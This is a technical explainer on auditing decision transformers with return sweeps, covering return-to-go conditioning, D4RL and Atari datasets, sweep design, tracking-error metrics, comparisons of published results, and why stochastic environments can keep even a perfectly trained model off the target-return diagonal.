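# Return sweeps on decision transformers: plotting achieved against requested return to audit what a model learned

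## How a decision transformer is asked for a return

A decision transformer is a neural network that chooses actions one after another in a task and takes as one of its inputs the total reward its user wants from the whole attempt. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design. It uses the transformer architecture familiar from language models and predicts the next item in a record of behaviour, much as those models predict the next item in text. The model should act like the best of its training data when the requested total is high and like the worst when it is low. Users have to check whether it does, and they can do this with a return sweep, which involves running one model at many requested totals and comparing each with the total it obtains.

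The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with acting for reward. At each time step the environment (a game, a simulated robot) is in some state, the model picks an action, and the environment gives a numerical reward. One complete run is an episode, and a rule for choosing actions is a policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over one episode. Many papers shrink later rewards by a discount factor before summing, but decision transformers use the plain sum, so a target return is in the same units as the score.

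### Learning from recorded episodes

Most reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error, but a decision transformer learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the analyst in this setting as receiving a fixed log and being unable to change the choices that produced it. If no episode in the log contains a certain manoeuvre, the training data has no example of what it would have earned.

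Such logs are usually of mixed quality. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a widely used collection of offline datasets, lists common sources of real data: human demonstrators, hand-written controllers, logs of people pursuing some other goal, and mixtures of several policies. Even a log from a single learning agent is mixed, because the agent starts out incompetent and improves. Returns within one dataset can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more.

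The simplest use of a log is behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict the recorded action from the state, without using returns. This works well when the demonstrators were experts. On mixed-quality data, the network imitates the failures as well as the successes, and its user has no way to request only the better behaviour.

Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, proposed labelling each episode with its return and giving the network that label as an input. This makes every episode usable, because a mediocre episode is a correct example of how to get a mediocre return, even if it is a poor example of how to get the most reward. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, and Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, developed much the same idea at the same time. "Upside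 down" refers to using reward as an input, where the usual methods predict it. Chen and colleagues replaced the earlier networks with a transformer that reads a stretch of recent history.

### Return-to-go and the training step

The label that the network sees is the return-to-go. For a recorded episode of T steps with rewards r, it is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end:

$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

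An episode with rewards 3, 3, 1 and 2 has returns-to-go of 9, 6, 3 and 2. The first is the return of the whole episode. Nobody can compute these labels until the episode ends, but every episode in a log has already ended.

Chen and colleagues write each episode as a sequence of triples, one per time step, each made up of a return-to-go, a state and an action, in that order. The network reads only the last K time steps, or 3K items, where K is its context length. They used K = 20 for the main simulated robots, 30 for most Atari games and 50 for Pong. Each item also carries a learned code for its time step, which matters because a return-to-go of 1,800 points means something different at step 500 than at step 900.

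Training draws random stretches of length K from the log. At each step the network sees the returns-to-go and states up to and including the present one, plus the earlier actions, and predicts the present action:

$$\hat{a}_t = f(\hat{R}_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \ldots, \hat{R}_t, s_t)$$

A mask inside the transformer keeps each prediction from using anything later in the sequence. For continuous actions, such as the torques at a robot's joints, the loss is the squared error between the predicted and recorded actions. For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, it is the cross-entropy, −log p(a), where p(a) is the probability the network gave to the recorded action. Both losses are averaged over the steps in the stretch. Chen and colleagues found no gain from also predicting states or returns, so their standard model learns to predict only actions.

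This loss doesn't compare requested returns with achieved ones, because the model never acts in the environment during training. The return-to-go affects behaviour only as far as it helps predict the recorded actions, and it may help very little where recent states and actions are already enough to predict the next action. Srivastava and colleagues found early on that plain networks given the request alongside the observation could learn to ignore the request and still reach a lower loss.

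The choice of loss also matters when the log contains several ways of earning the same return. Schmidhuber gives the example of two equally long paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right. With discrete actions, the network can learn to give each a probability of one half. With a continuous steering angle, squared error pulls the prediction towards the average of the recorded angles, which in this example points at the obstacle.

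### The run-time loop

At run time there is no hindsight, and the user supplies the number instead. The loop goes as follows.

1. Choose a target return and make it the first return-to-go.
2. Give the model the current return-to-go and state, with as many earlier steps as fit into its context, and take the action it outputs.
3. Carry out the action and note the reward and the new state.
4. Subtract the reward from the return-to-go, append the result to the history, and go back to step 2 until the episode ends.

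Suppose a task lasts four steps, the context length is 2 and the user asks for a return of 10. The rewards below are invented.

| Step | Return-to-go fed in | Earlier return-to-go still in context | Reward received | Return-to-go afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The achieved return is 9, one short of the target, and the return-to-go left at the end is 1. This remainder always equals the target return minus the achieved return, so anyone writing a sweep can use it to test the code. If the two don't match, the loop is probably subtracting rewards in one unit from a target in another. This is an easy mistake to make because implementations often rescale the return before it enters the network.

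The table uses the rewards from the recorded episode above, whose training labels were 9, 6, 3 and 2. At run time the model received 10, 7, 4 and 3. A training label is the return the episode went on to collect, but the run-time number is the return still being requested, and the loop does not check whether it is achievable. At step 4 the model is asked for 3 in a state from which perhaps no recorded episode collected more than 2, and its action then depends on how the network generalises.

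By step 3 the original 10 has also dropped out of the context. With K = 20 and an episode of up to 1,000 steps, from step 21 onwards the context contains the running remainders but not the original target.

The remainder can leave the range of the training labels in either direction. It falls below zero when the model earns more than requested, even in a task where no recorded return-to-go was negative. Negative rewards raise it, since subtracting a negative number adds to it. Srivastava and colleagues, whose agents used the same subtraction together with a countdown of the time left, saw this in the moon-landing game LunarLander and capped the remainder at an estimate of the highest achievable return. The basic loop of Chen and colleagues has no such cap, so two people sweeping the same model may get different curves if only one of them adds it.

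### The test environments and their data

Most of the evidence on decision transformers comes from two families of environment. One is simulated locomotion from D4RL, with three robots called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the task as running as fast as possible without falling, for at most 1,000 steps. Actions are continuous and every step brings a reward, so returns reach the thousands.

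Fu and colleagues built several datasets for each robot, and three of them recur in work on return conditioning:

- **Medium.** They trained a policy by trial and error, stopped early, and recorded a million steps of the half-trained result. Chen and colleagues put its score at about a third of an expert's.
- **Medium-replay.** This holds everything the learning agent did on its way to the medium level, from the first stumbles on.
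- **Medium-expert.** Equal amounts of medium and expert data, about two million steps in all. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) calls the result multimodal, and a request that falls between the two groups may have few recorded episodes behind it.

Medium-replay has the widest spread relative to its average. The dataset figures below come from *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023), and the last column gives the target returns that Chen and colleagues used for their benchmark scores.

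| Robot | Medium-replay, average return | Medium-replay, best episode | Expert data, average return | Target return in Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,093 | 4,985 | 10,656 | 6,000 |
| Hopper | 467 | 3,193 | 3,511 | 3,600 |
| Walker2d | 683 | 4,132 | 4,921 | 5,000 |

All three targets are higher than the return of the best medium-replay episode. A published medium-replay score for a decision transformer therefore usually comes from a single requested return that no recorded episode reached, and it does not show how the model behaves at returns the data covers.

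These figures are specific to one copy of the data. Fu and colleagues list 200,920 steps for Hopper medium-replay, while *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* reports 402,000, presumably because the collection has gone through several releases. The returns for a sweep should therefore be computed from the same files the model was trained on.

The other family is Atari video games, where the state is a screen image and the actions are discrete. Chen and colleagues used Breakout, Qbert, Pong and Seaquest. For each game, they trained on 500,000 of the 50 million steps (1%) that a trial-and-error agent had gathered while learning to play. This is also replay data, so its quality is mixed. Their target returns were roughly the best in the dataset for Breakout and Pong, and roughly five times the best for Qbert and Seaquest.

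Papers mostly report normalised scores. In D4RL the formula is

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}$$

so that random actions score 0 and an expert 100. For Atari, Chen and colleagues put a professional human player at 100. The scale can mislead. Their 76.9 raw points in Breakout become 267.5, because the human reference is only 30 points, while 1,129 points in Seaquest become 2.5. The target that goes into the model is a raw return, so a sweep should record achieved returns in raw units as well; normalising can wait until both axes get the same treatment.

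Comparing the decision transformer with behaviour cloning gives some indication of how much the return input matters. On Hopper's medium data, which all came from one policy, the decision transformer scored 67.6 and the clone 63.9. On medium-replay, they scored 82.7 and 27.6. Walker2d shows the same pattern, with 74.0 against 77.3 on medium and 66.6 against 36.9 on medium-replay. These results are consistent with the requested return picking out the better part of a mixture, but the locomotion clone was also a simpler kind of network, which could explain some of the difference. In the Atari experiments, the clone had the same architecture and settings but no return-to-go, and the results were less uniform. The decision transformer scored higher in Breakout (267.5 against 138.9) and Pong (106.1 against 85.2), but lower in Qbert (15.4 against 17.3). Each figure is an average over three training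 runs, with a spread of nearly 100 points for the decision transformer in Breakout.

### The return sweep

A return sweep keeps the trained model fixed and changes only the target return. At each target, the tester runs several episodes, averages the achieved returns and notes what the model did. Plotting average achieved return against target return gives the achieved-return curve. If a model always achieved exactly the target return, its curve would lie on the diagonal, where the two returns are equal. A behaviour cloning model doesn't take a target return as input, so its curve is horizontal apart from noise, which makes it the natural control.

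Chen and colleagues included such a sweep in their 2021 paper. Two years earlier, Srivastava and colleagues had run sweeps on their upside-down agents, with 100 episodes at each request. On LunarLander, one agent's achieved returns correlated with the requested returns at about 0.98. In a version of the game that gives all its reward at the end, Srivastava and colleagues compared two agents that differed only in the random seed used for training. One followed its requests closely. The other scored more than 200, which counts as solving the ordinary game, at most requests, and scored lower only when the request was very low. Both agents would probably have passed a test that requested a high score. These agents gathered their own data as they learned, so they are related to decision transformers but are not examples of them. Still, any single benchmark score can hide the same difference.

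An auditor uses a sweep to check whether the model can still produce the weak and middling behaviour in its training data, or only the high-return behaviour, and to find where changing the requested return no longer changes what the model does. The auditor also needs to consider what the sweep can miss, because it varies only the requested return, and two episodes can earn the same return in quite different ways.

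## Designing the sweep and scoring the curve

Anyone running a return sweep must choose which returns to request, how many episodes to run at each, which controls to add and how to score the curve. Published sweeps differ on all of these. Two groups compared the same two models on the same dataset and ranked them in opposite orders, probably in good part because they requested different returns.

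Chen and colleagues varied the requested return over a wide range on their Atari games and on the medium-replay data for the locomotion robots. They described achieved and requested returns as highly correlated on every task and almost perfectly matched on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They gave no correlation coefficient or episode count for this comparison.

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) made tracking its main result. To make the network use the returns-to-go, its model, RADT, handles them separately from the states and actions. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposed Q-ALIGN DT, which is penalised in training when a higher requested return leads to an action with a lower estimated value. Both groups also swept the original decision transformer (DT in the tables below), so their figures for it can be compared.

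| | Chen and colleagues | Tanaka and colleagues | Yang and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of targets | Wide, in places above the data | Bottom 5% to top 5% of the dataset's returns | One fixed minimum and maximum per robot |
| Spacing | Not given | 7 equally spaced targets | Steps of 100 raw points: at least 32 targets on Hopper, about 125 on HalfCheetah |
| Episodes per target | Not given | 100 (10 on Atari) | 30 |
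| Training seeds | Not given for the sweep | 3 | 5 |
| Score | Correlation, described in words | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
| Returns set to 0 and 100 | None | The lowest and highest target | D4RL's normalised scale |

### Range of targets

The tester should start by computing the return of every training episode, because the range of those returns is the natural range for the targets. Cutting off the extremes, as Tanaka and colleagues did, keeps one or two outlier episodes from determining the range. But it also leaves the best few percent of the data untested, and those are often the episodes a user most wants the model to reproduce.

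A wider range of requested returns may include some that are impossible to meet. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a target as feasible in a given situation if there are actions whose expected return equals it or comes arbitrarily close. Feasible targets can have gaps between them. For example, a game with a few discrete moves may offer expected returns of 10 and 50 but nothing between. Missing an infeasible target does not count against the model.

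Pei and colleagues also ran tests in which they removed some of the high-return episodes before training. This design is useful when the tester controls the data, because it creates a known weak spot in the return range and lets the tester look for its effect on the curve.

Requests for returns outside the range of the data are still worth running. The plot should clearly mark where the recorded returns end, and requests outside that range should be scored separately.

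### Spacing

Spacing the requested returns in equal steps gives every part of the return scale the same weight in the average error. Placing them at quantiles of the recorded returns, for instance at every tenth percentile, weights each part by how many episodes it contains.

Equal spacing and quantiles give very different targets for Hopper's medium-replay data, where the average return is 467 and the best is 3,193. Hopper returns rarely fall below zero, so no more than about 30% of those episodes can have earned over half the best return. Seven equally spaced targets from zero to the best return would include four at or above the halfway point. Quantiles would put most targets at the low end, so the tester would learn little about the good episodes.

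Equally spaced targets give the more readable curve, and a histogram of the training returns under the same axis shows how much data supports each point. The tester can then add targets where episodes cluster, which matters for the medium datasets because most of their returns fall in a narrow band. Every model that Tanaka and colleagues tested did poorly on the medium datasets for HalfCheetah and Ant, a four-legged robot, and they blame the skewed distribution of returns.

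The model's input can also limit how fine the steps should be. Lee, Nachum and colleagues, who trained a single decision transformer on 41 Atari games, sorted returns into whole-number buckets from −20 to 100. Targets in the same bucket give the model the same input, and a target of 150 has no bucket of its own. In their usual procedure, the model also generates its own target at every step, with a strong bias towards high returns. A sweep has to replace these targets with the tester's.

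### Episodes per target

The achieved return varies from episode to episode even when the target stays the same. If s is the standard deviation across episodes, the average of n independent episodes has a standard error of

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If episode returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their mean is 6.3 points with 10 episodes, 3.7 with 30 and 2.0 with 100. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, so a point based on 30 episodes could be 7 points too high or too low. Halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes.

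The spread of 20 is only an illustration, and the tester should measure the actual spread with a short pilot at a low, a middle and a high target. It can be much smaller than 20. Yang and Zhang report a root mean squared error of 1.24 for Q-ALIGN DT on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, with 30 episodes per target. That error includes sampling noise, so the typical spread must have been below about 7 points (1.24 × √30).

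Many targets with few episodes each can be as informative as few targets with many. On HalfCheetah, Yang and Zhang used about 3,750 episodes for one trained model, while Tanaka and colleagues used 700. Yang and Zhang's neighbouring targets are only 0.8 normalised points apart, far less than the uncertainty in each result, but 20 or 30 neighbouring results together can show the shape of the curve quite clearly. With seven targets, each result is more certain, but a short flat stretch or a sudden drop could go unnoticed in the wide gaps between them.

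### Training seeds

An audit of one model only requires sweeping that model. Claims about a method, such as "RADT tracks better than the decision transformer", require sweeping models trained with different random seeds, because retraining the same network with a new seed can change the curve.

Extra episodes don't remove this source of variation. If the curves of different seeds have a standard deviation of s_seed at some target, and the tester runs n episodes on each of S trained models, the standard error of the overall average is

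$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{seed}}^2}{S} + \frac{s^2}{S\,n}}$$

If returns have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds and 20 across episodes within a seed, three seeds with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 3.1 points. Running 1,000 episodes per seed only reduces it to 2.9. Five seeds with 30 episodes each reduce it to 2.8, using half as many episodes in total as the first design.

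Results in published sweeps can vary greatly between seeds. For the decision transformer on Qbert, Tanaka and colleagues report an average tracking error of 184.1 with a standard error across seeds of 137.0, so one or two of the three models must have behaved very differently from the rest. The compute needed for training often limits the number of seeds. Lee and colleagues trained their largest model once, which took eight days on 64 Google TPU chips. They trained a smaller version five times, and its median score across games was 0.79 of the human level with a standard deviation of 0.06.

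Averaging over seeds can also produce a curve that matches none of the models. If one model follows its requests exactly and another ignores them, their average is a straight line with half the proper slope. Averaging the two LunarLander agents of Srivastava and colleagues, which differed only in their seed, would have given a similar result. The tester should plot one curve per seed and add the average, if at all, as an extra line.

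### Start states and action sampling

Most environments start each episode in a slightly different state, and some starts are easier than others. Running every target from the same list of start states removes part of this luck from the comparison. For two targets with n episodes each, the standard error of the difference in achieved return is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

where r is the correlation between episodes that share a start. With a spread of 20 and 30 episodes, the standard error is 5.2 for unrelated starts (r = 0) and 3.7 if r is 0.5.

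The list must contain as many different starts as there are episodes. A decision transformer for continuous control chooses its actions deterministically, so if the simulator adds no randomness either, two episodes with the same start and target are identical. Thirty repeats from one start would then give no more information than one episode, and their standard error of zero would be misleading.

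With discrete actions, the tester must either take the most probable action or draw one at random. Lee and colleagues drew actions at random but excluded the least probable ones, using a cut-off they chose because it gave the highest scores. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but in a sweep the same cut-off might remove the poor moves that a low target should produce, making the lower end of the curve too high. If in doubt, the tester can repeat a few low targets without the cut-off. Whatever the rule, it should stay the same at every target and in every control.

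They also turned off "sticky actions", which randomly repeat the previous move, to reduce variation between their 16 episodes per game. This makes the averages more precise, but it may inflate the scores of a model that has memorised a sequence of moves. A sweep report should mention the setting.

### Controls

The behaviour-cloning control should differ from the model under test only in lacking the return input. For their control, Lee and colleagues removed the return from the training sequence and kept the architecture, settings and action sampling the same. At the largest model size, the decision transformer outscored the clone in 35 of the 41 games. The decision transformer was conditioned on high returns throughout, so this comparison covers only the upper end of the curve.

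Because the clone's curve is flat, the tester can pool all of its episodes into one estimate of its level. With 700 episodes and a standard deviation of 20, that estimate has a standard error of 0.8. The model's curve should cross the clone's line if the model can do both better and worse than the average of its data.

Chen and colleagues provide a second reference for the upper end with percentile behaviour cloning, which trains only on the best episodes. The scores below are for medium-replay data.

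| Robot | DT at its usual target | Clone of the best 10% | Clone of all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 40.8 | 4.3 |
| Hopper | 82.7 | 70.6 | 27.6 |
| Walker2d | 66.6 | 70.4 | 36.9 |

On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the decision transformer scored slightly lower when asked for a high return than a control that cloned only the best 10% of the data. The control needs plenty of data. In Breakout, where the whole training set was small, it scored 28.5 and the decision transformer scored 267.5.

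A third control is a model with the same architecture, trained on shuffled returns. The tester randomly reassigns total returns among the training episodes, then rebuilds each return-to-go by subtracting the rewards collected so far from the new total. The return-to-go still falls as rewards come in, but its starting value is unrelated to how the episode went. Shuffling the returns-to-go step by step would also destroy this falling pattern, so the control would differ from the real model in two ways.

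The shuffled model's curve shows how much the achieved return changes for reasons other than learned return conditioning. For example, an extreme target might be an unusual input that disturbs the network and makes the robot fall, which would lower the achieved return. A slope in the real model's curve is convincing only where it clearly exceeds the slope of this control. None of the three groups in the protocol table used the control, probably because it requires training another model.

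### What to log

The average at each target isn't enough to diagnose a strange curve afterwards. For every episode, the log should contain:

- the target in raw units, and the number that actually entered the network (for the locomotion robots, usually the target divided by 1,000)
- the achieved return in raw units
- the start state or environment seed, the training seed and the training step at which the tester froze the model
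- the length of the episode and why it ended
- the return-to-go and reward at every step
- the behavioural measurements that a later section describes.

The tester should choose which training checkpoint to sweep before seeing any curves, because the choice can change the score. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, for example, Yang and Zhang report a score of 57.1 for Q-ALIGN DT in their main results but 52.3 at the last training iteration.

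Episode length distinguishes a robot that earns a low return by moving slowly for 1,000 steps from one that falls over at once. When Yang and Zhang trained a version of their model with a frozen value network, the robot fell within the first few steps at low requested returns and earned almost nothing. Without episode lengths, a fall after a request for 200 could look like a fairly accurate response.

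The step-by-step record shows whether the model's behavior changes as it nears its target. Tanaka and colleagues plotted the average return-to-go over 100 episodes per target on Ant's medium-replay data. The decision transformer's return-to-go fell in nearly a straight line and ended far below zero at every target, so the model kept collecting reward at about the same pace after reaching the target. For RADT, the fall slowed and the return-to-go ended much closer to zero.

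### Four measures of the curve

Let g₁ to gₙ be the targets in increasing order and R̄ⱼ the average achieved return at target gⱼ. The mean absolute error is the average vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\bar{R}_j - g_j\right|$$

The root mean squared error squares the distances before averaging, so a few large misses weigh more than many small ones:

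$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\bar{R}_j - g_j\right)^2}$$

The local slope is the change in achieved return per point of extra request:

$$b_j = \frac{\bar{R}_{j+1} - \bar{R}_j}{g_{j+1} - g_j}$$

A slope of 1 means that the model gives exactly what the extra request asks for, and a slope of 0 that it does not respond. Rank correlation measures only whether higher requests lead to higher returns. The tester ranks the targets and the achieved returns separately, takes the difference dⱼ between the two ranks at each target, and computes

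$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

This version assumes that there are no ties. It is 1 for any curve that always rises and −1 for one that always falls.

The table applies these measures to four invented models, with targets spread evenly from 0 to 100 and no noise.

| Invented model | MAE | RMSE | Local slope | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks perfectly up to 40, then stays at 40 | 18.0 | 26.8 | 1, then 0 | 0.89 (allowing for ties) |
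| Always achieves 40 | 26.0 | 30.6 | 0 | undefined |
| Achieves half of every target | 25.0 | 28.9 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Achieves 30 more than every target | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1 | 1 |

All four models have an RMSE between 26 and 31, although one ignores its request and another responds perfectly but with an offset. A user could correct the last two models by adjusting the request, but not the second. The last two also have a rank correlation of 1, which shows that a "highly correlated" model can still be far from the diagonal.

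It helps to compare a model's tracking error with that of the best horizontal line. For targets spaced evenly from 0 to 100, this line represents a model that always achieves 50, with an RMSE of 28.9 and an MAE of 25. On HalfCheetah's medium data, four of the six models in Yang and Zhang's comparison had an RMSE between 28.1 and 29.2. This fits their remark that many such models behave much the same on HalfCheetah whatever the request. But a model that achieves half of every target would also have an RMSE of 28.9, so the plots are needed to confirm that a model ignores the request.

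**Noise affects the measures differently.** Tanaka and colleagues define error for single episodes, as the expected absolute difference between target and achieved return. Yang and Zhang average the 30 episodes at each target before measuring the distance. If a model asked for 50 achieves 50 on average, with normally distributed returns and a standard deviation of 20, its error is about 16 by Tanaka and colleagues' definition and zero by Yang and Zhang's. Both measures can be useful, since a user who runs the model once will experience the spread, but the two numbers shouldn't be compared. Pei and colleagues also distinguish average error from the spread, and they define error using the expected return of the chosen action to exclude the luck of a single run.

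Averaging over n episodes per target still leaves some noise, which raises the squared RMSE by about s²/n, where s is the spread of returns at each target. With s = 20 and n = 30, a perfect model would score around 3.7 instead of 0. The tester can estimate s²/n from the logged episodes and subtract it from the squared RMSE before taking the root.

Slope estimates are least precise when targets are close together. With 100 episodes per target and a spread of 20 on their own scale, the seven targets of Tanaka and colleagues give each slope between neighbours a standard error of 0.17. For neighbouring HalfCheetah targets in the finer sweep, with 30 episodes each, the error would be 6.4, too large to distinguish a slope of 0 from 1. Fitting a straight line through 25 neighbouring targets, which span about 19 points, reduces the error to 0.13. Rank correlation, by contrast, is unreliable when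 there are few targets. With seven, a model that ignored the requested return would still reach 0.71 or more about one time in twenty.

### Averages over several tasks

Papers usually average the tracking error over many datasets, and a single dataset can dominate the average. Tanaka and colleagues report two different pairs of headline figures for how much RADT reduces the decision transformer's error. The figures are 44.6% for the robots and 65.5% for Atari in their results section and appendix, but 54.9% and 34.4% in their introduction.

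Adding up the errors in the paper's result tables gives reductions of 44.8% and 68.8%. This supports the first pair of figures, with a close match for the robots and a rough one for Atari. The figures in the introduction are close to the share of error remaining, so somebody may have confused that with the reduction.

The Atari figure depends heavily on Qbert, where the error fell from 184.1 to 40.7. In the other three games together, it fell by 49%. Because all targets lie between 0 and 100, an average error of 184 also means that many achieved returns were far outside that range. The reduction may come more from correcting this in one or two models with very large errors than from closer tracking in general.

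### How the range can reverse a ranking

Published sweeps conflict most sharply on HalfCheetah's medium-replay data. Tanaka and colleagues report a lower error for RADT than for the decision transformer (1.8 versus 7.2). Yang and Zhang, who retrained both with the official code, report a higher error for RADT (50.15 versus 30.93).

The two papers use different scales. Tanaka and colleagues set 0 and 100 at the ends of their range for each dataset, because achievable returns differ so much between datasets that D4RL's common scale makes the results hard to compare. Changing the scale multiplies both models' errors by the same factor, so it cannot reverse their order. The choice between absolute and squared errors could in principle, as could differences in training, but the range of targets is the more obvious explanation.

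Yang and Zhang say their sweep runs from the minimum to the maximum return of each dataset, but their appendix lists only one pair of limits for each robot, and each robot has three datasets. The HalfCheetah limits, −280.2 and 12,135.0, can't be those of the medium-replay data, whose best episode earned 4,985. They are almost certainly the random and expert scores that D4RL uses as its 0 and 100. Hopper's listed maximum of 3,234.3 also suggests this, since it is lower than the average return of Hopper's expert data.

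On that scale, the best HalfCheetah episode in the medium-replay data scores 42.4, so about 72 of the 125 targets were higher than anything in the training data. The data for the other two robots include much higher scores, and the errors change accordingly.

| Medium-replay data | Best recorded episode, D4RL scale | DT, Tanaka and colleagues (MAE) | DT, Yang and Zhang (RMSE) | RADT, Tanaka and colleagues (MAE) | RADT, Yang and Zhang (RMSE) |
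|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 42.4 | 7.2 | 30.93 | 1.8 | 50.15 |
| Walker2d | 90.0 | 8.1 | 18.67 | 4.0 | 14.27 |
| Hopper | 98.7 | 12.2 | 11.38 | 4.4 | 6.49 |

HalfCheetah is the easiest of the three robots for both models when targets stay inside the data, but the hardest for both when targets go up to expert level. In the latter case, the robots' order of difficulty follows how much of the target range lies beyond the data. Three robots is a small sample, but this pattern is hard to explain if the range doesn't matter.

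For the decision transformer, the figure of 7.2 rules out a flat curve within the data, because the best horizontal line over seven equally spaced targets would have an error of 28.6. The figure of 30.93 is much less informative. In the table of invented models, the one that tracked up to 40 and then stayed flat had an RMSE of 26.8, and the one that always achieved 40 had 30.6. The measured value is closer to the second, so the retrained decision transformer may have responded less than the one in the earlier paper. But these two models differ by less than 4 points, even though one tracks the available data perfectly and the other doesn't track it at all, and moderate error elsewhere would make up that difference.

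RADT's RMSE of 50.15 is too high for a model that levels off near the top of its data. A model that tracked perfectly up to 42.4 and scored 0 at every higher request would have an RMSE of 55.5, so RADT may have followed requests within the range of its data and failed on higher ones. Its training run may also have failed. On the other eight datasets that Yang and Zhang tested, RADT had a lower error than the decision transformer. Without this dataset, RADT's average error would fall from 18.6 to 14.4, and the decision transformer's from 21.4 to 20.2.

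Scoring the two parts of the range separately avoids most of this problem. Over targets from 0 to 40, the RMSE is 0 for the invented model that tracks up to 40 and 23.1 for the one that always achieves 40. Over targets from 40 to 100, it is 34.6 for both.

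## What curve a perfectly trained model would give

Tracking error measures how far a model's curve is from the diagonal, so using it to judge a model assumes that a good model's curve would lie on the diagonal. When luck affects returns, a model can learn everything in its training data and still miss the diagonal by a wide margin. The tester therefore needs to know what curve a perfectly trained model would give with the same data and environment.

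### The policy an exact fit produces

A faultless model here means one that reaches the lowest possible training loss with unlimited data. For discrete actions, the loss is lowest when the model gives each action the frequency it has in the data at the same state and return-to-go. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write this policy using Bayes' rule:

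$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

Here β(a|s) is how often the recorded policies took action a in state s, P(g|s,a) is how often a return-to-go of g followed that action in that state, and P(g|s) is how often it followed the state regardless of the action. The state includes any history in the model's input.

Suppose the recorded policies turned left at a junction 80% of the time, and a return of 50 followed 10% of the left turns and 40% of the right turns. Left turns followed by a return of 50 then make up 8% of the data (0.8 × 0.1), and so do right turns followed by a return of 50 (0.2 × 0.4). When asked for a return of 50, a perfectly trained model therefore turns each way half the time. It does so even though turning right is four times as likely to lead to 50, because the data contains four times as many left turns.

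The formula depends only on how often each action led to the requested return, not on what the action earned at other times, so luck can mislead the model.

Continuous returns rarely repeat exactly, so *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula with probability densities in place of the two return probabilities. Continuous actions are harder to handle because squared error favours the average of the recorded actions, as in Schmidhuber's obstacle example. The analysis below therefore applies to models that choose among recorded actions, and to continuous control only where the recorded actions nearly agree.

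### When the diagonal is the right standard

In a deterministic environment, the same action in the same state always produces the same reward and next state. If a user requests a return that at least one recorded episode earned from the current start state, the faultless model gives positive probability only to actions taken in such episodes. Each of these actions produces the same reward and next state as it did in the recorded episode, so subtracting the reward from the requested return gives that episode's return-to-go label at the next step.

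The model is now in another recorded state with another recorded return-to-go, so the same reasoning applies at every step. At the last step, the remaining requested return equals the last reward. Every episode therefore achieves exactly its target, and the curve is the diagonal. This requires the remaining requested return to appear in the data from every state the model reaches. In a deterministic environment, that is guaranteed if the original requested return appears in the data from the starting state.

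*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes the D4RL locomotion tasks and Atari games as deterministic or nearly so. Luck is therefore a poor explanation when a curve for one of these tasks leaves the diagonal inside the range of the data. Incomplete training or averaging continuous actions would be more plausible. The same applies to the HalfCheetah models of Yang and Zhang that behaved much the same whatever return was requested.

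In a deterministic environment, random start states don't move the curve off the diagonal as long as the data contains the requested return from each of them. If half the start states never led to a return of 50, the data doesn't determine what the model should do from those states when asked for 50, and the average over all starts may miss the diagonal.

### A gamble

Now suppose an episode consists of a single choice between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always returns 5. The gamble returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average return is 1. Both actions appear equally often in the data.

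| Target return | Share of recorded episodes with this return | Action in those episodes | Average achieved return of a faultless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | gamble | 1 |
| 5 | 50% | safe | 5 |
| 10 | 5% | gamble | 1 |

Every recorded return of 10 came from the gamble, so a perfectly trained model always gambles when asked for 10, and nine times out of ten it gets nothing. Its curve rises from 1 to 5 and then falls back to 1. A behaviour-cloning control, which would choose each action half the time, averages 3, so asking for the highest return in the data gives a worse result than making no request.

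The usual scores are misleading here. Over the three targets, the perfectly trained model has a mean absolute error of 3.3, a root mean squared error of 5.2 and a rank correlation of zero. A model that always took the safe option, whatever return was requested, would have the same mean absolute error and a lower root mean squared error of 4.1.

The returns of single episodes show the cause. At a target of 10, every episode returns either 0 or 10, for an average of 1. At a target of 5, every episode returns 5.

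*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a more extreme case: one action always returns 10, and another returns 100 with probability 0.01. A model asked for 100 chooses the second action and gets an average return of 1.

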